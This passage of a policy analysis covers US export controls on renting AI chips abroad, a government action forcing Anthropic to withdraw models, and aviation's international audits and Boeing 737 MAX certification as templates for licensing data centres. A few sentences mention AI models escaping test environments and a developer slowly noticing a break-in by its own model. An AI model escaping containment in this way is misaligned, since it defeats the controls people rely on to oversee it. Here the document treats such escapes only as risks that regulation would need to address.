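US bargaining power also depends on what other suppliers offer. An operator will accept inspections to get Nvidia's best chips if nobody else sells anything comparable, but may refuse if a Chinese supplier offers chips that are nearly as good without inspections. Chavez warned in 2025 that China's progress in chips and cloud computing was leaving less time to settle terms in the Gulf. Operators that mainly run existing models could probably switch to Chinese chips sooner than those that train new ones, because a frontier training run needs a very large number of fast chips working together.

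The US may also be reluctant to use its position as supplier to impose strict conditions. Since 2025 its government has promoted exports of American AI technology, partly to keep customers away from Chinese alternatives, and strict conditions make that harder. But some conditions can remain when policy changes. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review them case by case. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the Chinese recipient has shown sufficient security procedures.

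That is an exception to the usual aim of these controls, which is to keep computing power away from China and other rivals. A safety regulator would want every large data centre to follow the same rules, including those run by rivals, because a model that escapes or helps someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever it was trained. But a Chinese operator could not have become a validated end user under either version of the data centre programme, however good its security was, so it had nothing to gain from meeting the American standard and might well have seen it as directed against China.

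Nuclear suppliers have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. One way to reduce it for AI would be to let any data centre qualify under an international safety standard, wherever its owner is based, and let each exporting country decide separately whom to supply. A Chinese data centre could then be certified without gaining a right to American chips, though the certificate would be less useful to it without that right.

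## US export law in 2026: rented computing power and access to models

Until November 2026, US export law allowed a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips to rent them in another country, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

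BIS closed most of this route on 19 November with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

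### How the licence requirement works

BIS controls the chips by their end use, meaning what somebody will do with them, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, but China is by far the most important for AI.

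The rule also applies to customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will consider each licence application on its merits, as it has done since January for some chip sales to China under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The requirement can also apply long after the chips arrive. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant number to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the chips' current holder played no part in the original sale, so buying second-hand machines does not avoid the requirement. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a little American technology, but that exemption does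 not apply here.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to change anything before the deadline.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social media user sees. It considers these systems less of a threat to national security.

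A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. The requirement applies regardless of the nationality of the data centre's customers, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

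Compute becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP, the export-control measure of chip performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 whether it uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers but each one is half as long. An operator therefore doesn't need to know which its customer uses, although not knowing would be a problem if it were counting training operations.

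The threshold is equal to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year. At 40% of the H100's peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, those chips would perform:

760 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

That is close to the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations. The same chips would need about two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-tier country order more than twice as much each year without a licence.

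The threshold limits the size of the cluster, whereas thresholds in most AI safety laws are based on the number of operations used to train a model. An operator can check compliance by counting the chips it has set aside for a customer, without estimating utilisation or looking at the customer's work.

BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unit. Some hypothetical cases show how the threshold would work for data centres in a country such as Norway.

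| Arrangement | TPP supplied to Chinese-owned customers | Licence needed for remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in one data centre | 11.1 million | No |
| 500 H100s in each of two linked data centres | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 700 H100s, with 200 more a year later | 14.2 million | Yes, once the total passes 12 million |
| 20,000 H100s recommending products for an online shop | 316 million | No |
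| 20,000 H100s training a model for a French developer | None | No |

A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. The 7,000 chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about 14 months, if the developer used a training method that needs little communication between sites. BIS could argue that the developer's software had linked the data centres. But the requirement depends on what a supplier or operator knows, and each operator might know only about its own 700 chips. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects for industry comments.

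Running a finished model (inference) is much easier to split up than training one, because each copy can work alone. A developer could put copies in many small data centres without connecting them. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference, although BIS wants to prevent both.

### Checking owners without checking safety

The rule gives a foreign data centre operator a strong reason to investigate its customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries or Macau. Its January 2024 proposal for cloud companies had focused mainly on owners with stakes of at least 25%. The new rule can bind both the owner and the operator of a data centre.

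An operator may now need US permission to take on a customer, even if it bought and installed all its chips years ago. An operating licence would work in much the same way but depend on different facts. Under the US rules, an operator could serve the French developer in the table without permission even if the developer trained a dangerous model, skipped every safety test and left the weights unguarded. The operator would need permission to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company training software that reads X-rays, however careful the company was.

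BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its concerns, and a safety regulator would worry about at least the first two. But BIS is trying to keep computing power from countries that might use it for these purposes. A safety regulator would also have to ask whether a model could help anyone else with them.

Only the exception for recommender systems depends on what the customer is doing, and an operator would find that hard to check. ByteDance runs social media apps and also develops advanced AI models. Workload classification would not show whether the exception applies, because companies have to train recommender systems too. An operator that saw a large training job on ByteDance's machines might have to examine the code or take the company's word for what it was.

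Checking ownership can also be difficult. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records to investigate illicit trade. C4ADS describes a "web" of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that the company is suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to its chips. Specialists with trade records can't settle who owns one of the region's largest chip importers, so an ordinary data centre operator will probably struggle to identify the owners of a shell company that wants 800 chips.

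### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

The market reacted within days. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their models abroad.

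These companies could have applied for licences, but many evidently preferred to wait, which is understandable when BIS decides case by case and nobody has seen its first decisions. An operating licence could have the same effect if the regulator doesn't publish what a data centre has to do to pass, because lenders may stop financing new data centres even before the regulator has refused a licence.

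A week before the rule appeared, SemiAnalysis supported some export controls in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. The law firm Morrison Foerster has a different complaint, that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deals that gave Chinese companies remote access. This could matter a great deal to operators who relied on BIS's old position.

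BIS may also be unable to enforce the new requirement, since it has struggled to enforce the old ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, equal to almost 80% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. C4ADS believes its findings understate the problem because it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that BIS did not set out its evidence against each of the five countries or show that more licences would work better than enforcing existing controls.

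Smugglers could also move their operations, probably to Japan, Taiwan and Europe, according to Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, but it might hesitate to use these measures against close allies.

The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there need no export licence. Pilz's organisation estimates that these data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips, and that ByteDance accounts for most of that share. It expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, though this estimate is very uncertain and ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 chips no faster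 than an H100 would be 13 times the threshold that applies abroad.

The government may not mind this gap very much. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because they know that Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. But the 2024 proposal for US cloud companies has stalled, so the government now expects a data centre in Malaysia to investigate its Chinese customers more thoroughly than one in Texas.

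Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. BIS reasoned the same way when it aligned its rental controls with its shipping controls. Huang drew a different conclusion, calling remote access "a feature of the last policy", meaning that the government had allowed it on purpose. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would put controls on remote access into law.

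### The export action against Anthropic

In June 2026, five months before the rental rule, the Commerce Department used export law against AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the market worldwide. It cited a cybersecurity risk, as Nolan reported.

According to the fullest account, which Microsoft's Brad Smith gave Nolan, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and Anthropic refused. They then used export law in a way that made the company withdraw it at home and abroad. Smith said the government had wanted to stop everyone from using the model, though many foreign politicians thought the United States had meant to cut off other countries.

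Export law is an awkward way to do that because it ordinarily governs what goes to foreigners. The order probably cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not quickly and reliably separate its foreign users from the rest.

The legal basis for the action against Anthropic was also doubtful. People who use a model such as Fable send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but they don't get a copy of the weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has historically not treated this kind of access as an export, because software that foreigners use on an American server but cannot download has not left the country. Legal experts doubted that the action would have survived a challenge in court.

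The restriction eased before a court had settled the question, and Fable 5 was available again by early July. By then officials had also pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and offer them only to government-vetted partners. OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. The government had published no standard for either decision and had not disclosed how it chose the partners, so other developers could not learn from these cases how to avoid the same treatment.

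The action drew political criticism abroad. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight, and a French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in relying too heavily on a few suppliers. Governments that agree will be less willing to accept a licensing scheme that one country can switch off.

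### Is export law standing in for a safety licence?

Smith's complaint that the government had only one tool persuasively explains what happened to Anthropic. Officials believed a particular model was dangerous, and no law allowed them to suspend it for that reason. A model licence of the kind Microsoft proposed in 2023 would have given them that power, and it would have come with published conditions and, presumably, a right of appeal.

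Smith has a stake in this, since Microsoft has wanted clear rules for years and sells AI services to the foreign customers whom the shutdown alarmed. The missing licence was also partly the government's choice, since an executive order in June set up a voluntary review of new models before release and explicitly avoided a formal licensing system. Critics told Nolan that the result still looked like a licensing regime, but without legislation or clear rules.

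Smith's argument explains the November rule far less well. BIS calls that rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, which is fair, because the aim was still to keep advanced computing power away from China. Cloud computing had made it possible to use a chip without importing it, so BIS adjusted its definitions to cover this. A safety licence would not have achieved that aim, since the US government would still want to deny chips to a Chinese developer that met every safety standard.

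The November rule, which repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, also removed the only export category written specifically for model weights. BIS can still tell an individual company that it needs a licence, but officials who wanted to withdraw another model would have even less written law to cite than they had in June.

An operating licence for data centres would have helped only a little in June. Anthropic's compute providers could have enforced a decision about Fable 5, but someone else would have had to make it, and enforcing it might have required stopping everything the company ran.

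## Aviation: how states audit one another's safety oversight

A country that licenses its compute providers may push developers to rent chips in a country that doesn't. Civil aviation has a similar problem, because an airline could set up under a weak regulator and fly to countries with strict ones. Governments deal with this by accepting one another's licences, auditing the regulators that issue them, and restricting flights from countries whose regulators fail these audits.

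### From a national certificate to a foreign runway

In December 1944, after about a month of talks among 52 governments, negotiators signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets minimum safety standards but leaves the licensing of airlines, aircraft and pilots to national regulators, which sometimes let the manufacturer do part of the checking.

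Suppose a Mexican airline wants to fly to Houston:

1. Mexico writes ICAO's standards into its own law, and tells ICAO where its rules differ.
2. Mexico's regulator licenses the pilots, certifies that each aircraft is fit to fly and certifies the airline as an operator.
3. The United States recognises the pilots' licences and the aircraft's certificates under Article 33 of the Convention, as long as Mexico's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.
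4. The airline applies to the US Department of Transportation for a permit. Before issuing one, the department asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, whether its Mexican counterpart can oversee international airlines properly, according to the FAA.

Under Article 33, countries don't have to re-examine every foreign pilot and aircraft, but Americans on the flight therefore depend on the quality of Mexico's regulator. A US inspector can look over the aircraft in Houston but can't tell from that how carefully Mexico tested the pilot or checked the airline's maintenance.

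### What ICAO's audits measure

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national regulators since 1999. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes the method. Auditors work through 790 questions on eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. A country that builds no aircraft can skip the questions about aircraft design. The score is the percentage of applicable questions that the country answers satisfactorily.

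Each question also belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a working safety system. These are the average scores for the 159 countries in ICAO's ten-year comparison:

| What the country needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| A regulator with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
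| Guidance and tools for those staff | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Proper licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing inspection of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five elements, which mostly cover laws, staff and procedures, improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while the last three, which cover putting these into practice, improved by only 3.7. Countries evidently find it easier to write rules and hire inspectors than to make an airline fix what the inspectors find. The same could easily happen with data centres, where a government might pass a good licensing law but never order a powerful local company to stop a training run.

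The overall average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7% over the decade, and ICAO put it at 69% for 2025. The score measures how well a regulator meets ICAO's requirements, not how safe its airlines are. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported a score of 70.05%, lower than in its previous audit, although the auditors found no significant safety issues. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*. This doesn't make Nigerian flights safer than New Zealand's; Nigeria had spent almost three years correcting the faults found in its last audit, and ICAO had returned to check the corrections.

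Every question also counts equally towards the overall score, so a missing procedure can lower a country's score as much as a missing inspection. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions with the greatest effect on safety, and an AI audit would need a similar score.

Another weakness is that scores can go out of date, and ICAO is slow to replace them. In countries audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, ICAO found 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities in 2025, along with seven postponements. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to cover all its members. The official now in charge of the audits wants to explore time limits on old results.

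The number of accidents the audits have prevented is hard to estimate. The actual number of fatal accidents is well below ICAO's projection, which is based on the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft and other safety measures also improved, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the audits.

### How the United States and the EU give the standards force

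ICAO can publish a poor score, but it can't ground an airline. The pressure to improve comes largely from countries with big aviation markets, which can deny foreign airlines access.

The FAA began assessing foreign regulators in 1992 and publishing the results in 1994. Its 2022 policy statement on GovInfo defines two ratings. Category 1 means that a country's regulator meets ICAO standards, so the country's airlines may seek new routes to the United States, and US airlines may sell seats on those airlines' flights under a US flight code. Category 2 means that the regulator does not meet the standards. The FAA draws on ICAO's audit findings but also makes its own visits. One was a five-day visit to Kazakhstan, which *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) described as a key step towards US flights by Air Astana.

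The FAA's first assessments found deficiencies at two-thirds of the regulators it examined. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA presents as broad evidence that the programme works. This evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list if their airlines have no US business and their regulators have little contact with the FAA. A country that failed its assessment and stopped trying to pass would eventually drop out of the figures.

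The 2022 policy also made the pressure start sooner. Once the FAA notifies a regulator of a safety concern and selects it for reassessment, that country's airlines can't expand their US services until the process ends. A government therefore has less to gain by dragging out the assessment.

The European Union goes further and has, since 2006, kept a list of airlines that may not fly there at all. It can ban one airline or, if it doesn't trust a country's regulator, every airline that regulator has certified. In 2007 it banned all of Indonesia's airlines, and it cleared the last of them in 2018. The EU can still admit a well-run airline from a weakly regulated country, whereas a US downgrade affects every airline in the country.

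### Mexico's downgrade and recovery

On 25 May 2021 the United States lowered Mexico's aviation safety rating from Category 1 to Category 2. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add any, and US airlines had to stop using their own flight codes to sell seats on Mexican-operated flights. Mexican airlines also couldn't switch to larger aircraft on their US routes (Aviation Week, *FAA Restores Mexico’s Safety Rating, Enabling Transborder Expansion For Mexican Airlines*).

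The downgrade did more damage because air travel was recovering from the pandemic. According to Argus, the three main Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% by the first half of 2023. Some of that loss may have had other causes, but the airlines were bound to lose share while they couldn't add flights in a growing market.

The FAA gave Mexico's regulator technical help and sent experts several times. It restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023, after almost 28 months (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). ch-aviation reported that the Mexican transport ministry then expected about 50 new routes in the short term.

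The sanction penalizes airlines for their regulator's failings, which seems unfair but gives a country's most influential aviation companies a reason to want a competent regulator. It doesn't always work quickly. The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in 2015, partly because the Thai regulator had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Thailand didn't regain Category 1 until April 2025, after correcting 36 faults that the FAA had identified in a reassessment begun the previous November, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, a statement from the Thai regulator, CAAT.

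A freeze on growth could also be useful in licensing compute providers. A regulator reluctant to suspend a large data centre could instead stop the provider from installing more chips or accepting new AI developers until it fixed the problem, while still letting it serve existing customers. That would suit slow failures such as poor record keeping, but not an emergency such as a model breaking out of its test environment.

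### An international organisation that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. Its twelve co-authors, who include Heim and two Microsoft employees, want governments to create an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforce them. It would not certify individual companies or cover military AI.

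| | Aviation | The AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | ICAO | The International AI Organization |
| Who issues licences? | National aviation regulators | National AI regulators |
| What needs a licence? | Airlines, aircraft and pilots | Advanced models, their developers and large data centres |
| Whom do the international auditors examine? | The national regulator | The national regulator |
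| What happens if a country fails? | Other countries may restrict its airlines | Other countries refuse its AI products and withhold chips |

The operating licence is one of three national licences the organisation could require. Trager and colleagues suggest it for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would have to account for every such chip it bought, protect its customers' models from attack, and report customers who were training frontier models or using them for high-risk purposes. It could not supply compute to an unlicensed developer or for an unlicensed project. An operator that broke these rules could lose its licence.

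The suggested threshold for licensing a model is 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about a month to perform that many, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent. Both are now low, since the same chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, and the scheme would cover many data centres that could never train a leading model. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the model threshold over time.

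To certify Norway, for example, the organisation would check that Norwegian law required these licences and that the regulator could enforce them. An auditor might ask how many of the regulator's staff could test a data centre's isolation, what problems they had found and whether the operators had fixed them. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who has to enter the facility being checked, the auditor wouldn't have to enter the data centre. Trager and colleagues prefer this approach because international staff who examined leading developers closely could learn their training methods and pass them on. But the auditor would see the industry mostly through the regulator's records, which a government could alter to protect a national champion.

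Some countries may have large data centres but few people qualified to inspect them. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of these countries' governments, which would still impose any penalties. ICAO organised comparable help after it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the regulator's staff.

### What would happen to a developer that moved

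Suppose a developer tries to avoid France's licensing rules by renting 50,000 chips in a country that has no such rules. If France belonged to the scheme and the host country was not certified, the developer couldn't sell its model in France or any other member country, and the host country couldn't buy more chips from members. If the members included the largest markets, the developer would save the cost of safety testing but lose most of its customers, which would be a bad trade for almost any commercial company.

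The import ban is an important addition to Egan and Heim's threat to withhold chips because it takes effect no matter how many chips the host country already has.

Members might be tempted not to enforce the ban, since enforcing it would cut off their access to useful products and they could leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would risk losing its own certificate. This makes the scheme harder to ignore but also more fragile, because if one or two of the biggest markets left, others might follow.

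They argue that trade law allows these restrictions, because governments may restrict trade to protect safety or national security as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A shared international standard would help a government show that it was not simply protecting its own companies.

Finding out where a model came from is the harder problem. An airliner displays its registration and has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect it. A file of model weights carries no reliable sign of where a developer trained it, and people can use the model over the internet without importing anything. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

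France could require a developer to name the data centres where it trained its model, then ask the licensed compute providers running them whether they had supplied enough compute for that training. If the developer had secretly done all its training elsewhere, no provider would confirm its account. But if it had done only the last and most sensitive part elsewhere, such as removing the model's safety training, the missing compute could be too little to notice.

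The proposed ban is also very broad. It would cover any product whose supply chain involves AI from an uncertified country, which could include a car whose brakes an engineer designed with a foreign chatbot's help. No customs service could check that. A ban on selling access to the model itself would be narrower and much easier to enforce.

Neither version would stop a developer that doesn't need customers in member countries. A criminal group could use its model privately, a government could build one for its own agencies, and anyone could publish a model's weights for free.

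### Where the comparison with aviation weakens

Governments broadly agree about air safety because no country gains when its airliners crash, and one that lets its airlines neglect safety endangers its own citizens. With AI, a government may believe that looser rules will help its developers overtake a rival's. Trager and colleagues concede that the most powerful countries' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation, and that some might use the organisation to spy on others' developers. They suggest reserving seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which might persuade those countries to join but would also give them more say over the rules that bind them.

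Air accidents are also hard to miss. ICAO counted 85 on about 38 million scheduled commercial flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, killing 387 people. Regulators can track these figures each year and investigate each crash. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, and even a developer can take months to notice a break-in by its own model, as Anthropic did. An AI auditor would therefore have to judge regulators mainly by their procedures, with little evidence of whether those procedures prevented harm.

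AI also changes faster than aviation, but this is less of a problem than it first appears, because the proposed organisation would audit governments rather than developers. ICAO published new audit questions in 2024 to replace those of 2020 and gave countries more than eight months to prepare. OpenAI rebuilt its containment measures twice between August and November 2026, so an ICAO-style audit of the company would be out of date within weeks. A regulator's legal powers, budget and staff change much more slowly than a research cluster does. The national regulator would have to keep up with the developers, and the international auditors would check whether it was doing so.

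Aviation's system also took a long time to build. The FAA began assessing foreign regulators 48 years after the Chicago Convention, and ICAO's universal audits began seven years after that. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit. The Chicago negotiators reached agreement faster than that, but they were only creating the institution, and the means of enforcing its standards came decades later.

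Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes a case study of ICAO by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, alongside studies of bodies that deal with nuclear power, climate science and finance. Microsoft concludes that governments should ask which functions AI needs instead of looking for a single institution to copy. It uses ICAO as its model for setting common standards. It also argues that formal treaties were easier to agree at the end of the Second World War than they are now, and expects overlapping organisations to govern AI.

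Common standards would do little unless somebody attached consequences to them. Aviation's history is encouraging here, because the United States started rating foreign regulators on its own, without waiting for a new treaty. A few large markets could do the same for AI, and Trager and colleagues consider starting with a small group of countries.

The United States, the obvious country to lead such a group, would currently fail its test because it licenses neither advanced models nor the data centres that train them. If the EU and Japan started certifying countries under these standards, they would have to refuse ChatGPT and Claude, and few governments would volunteer for that after the complaints when Fable 5 was unavailable for a few weeks in June. The EU and Japan also couldn't credibly threaten to withhold chips from the United States, whose companies design most of them. The downgrade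 worked on Mexico because its airlines needed American passengers. No group of countries has similar leverage over American AI companies, except perhaps the EU through its market, so the scheme would probably have to wait until Congress passed a licensing law.

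## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX and checks delegated to industry

A national regulator can do well in an international audit and still leave much of the checking to the companies it regulates. The FAA has always relied on aircraft makers in this way. A licensed compute provider would similarly check AI developers on a regulator's behalf. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly delegated checks can fail.

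### How Boeing's staff certify Boeing's aircraft

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate lets the manufacturer build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate work on all three to a manufacturer, and has done so with Boeing, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report by Congress's research service.

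Under this programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, the manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who inspect, test and issue approvals for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but the FAA says they are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them" while they do this work.

The FAA has few people of its own to do these checks. Its largest certification office, in Seattle, had about 40 staff in 2021 and dealt mainly with Boeing. Delegating routine work was supposed to free them to examine new or safety-critical designs.

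In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. These figures come from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The share was not unusual, since in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

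### What the FAA missed

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and were mounted further forward, which made its nose more likely to pitch up in some rare conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down automatically.

MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push it down during a normal climb. Each time the pilots corrected this, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed the nose down again, for as long as the false reading lasted.

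Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS, a safety-critical system, but later delegated final approval to Boeing. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, and the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, that September. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

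On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Within about two weeks, the FAA ordered new procedures for pilots. By late November, it estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the acceptable limit. Without a software fix, it expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency decided that Boeing had to redesign MCAS, but that the new procedures would control the risk until July 2019.

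On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. China and the European Union grounded the MAX immediately. The FAA followed on 13 March and did not let it fly again until November 2020.

Delegation explains the second crash less well than the first, because by then the FAA had done its own analysis and knew that the software was dangerous. It thought it could wait a few months for the fix.

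### Why the delegated checks failed

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, concluded that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence.

In a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of its authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House investigators found several cases in which representatives kept important safety information from the FAA because no rule required them to pass it on. Some had raised the problems inside Boeing instead.

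The FAA already had reason to worry about this when it delegated MCAS to Boeing. Eight months earlier, in January 2016, a settlement between them took effect, resolving 13 enforcement cases and investigations, which had found that Boeing staff who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing. The company paid $12 million at first and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015, when most of the violations took place, were more than $80 billion.

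Better-informed FAA engineers might not have been enough either. The House investigators found that senior FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in ways that favoured Boeing's business, including in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables. An AI regulator could face the same pressure to favour a developer that its government considers important to the economy or national security.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

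Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020) lists the main changes:

- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's design-certification unit, and can remove one at any time.
- It cannot delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to it.
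- Supervisors at airliner manufacturers who harass or threaten unit members face fines, and neither the company nor the FAA can stop members from talking to FAA staff.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA, airlines and pilots about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input if a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.
- The FAA must audit each manufacturing unit at least every seven years.

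The law also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and restricts people who move between the FAA and the companies it oversees. For example, a certification official who joins a manufacturer they used to oversee cannot represent it before the FAA for two years.

Separately, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. This remedy was poorly suited to MCAS, because the flaw was in the approved design and even a perfect inspection of each finished aircraft would have missed it. It was better suited to the 787, whose problem was production quality. The FAA also limited production of the MAX after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024. By the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

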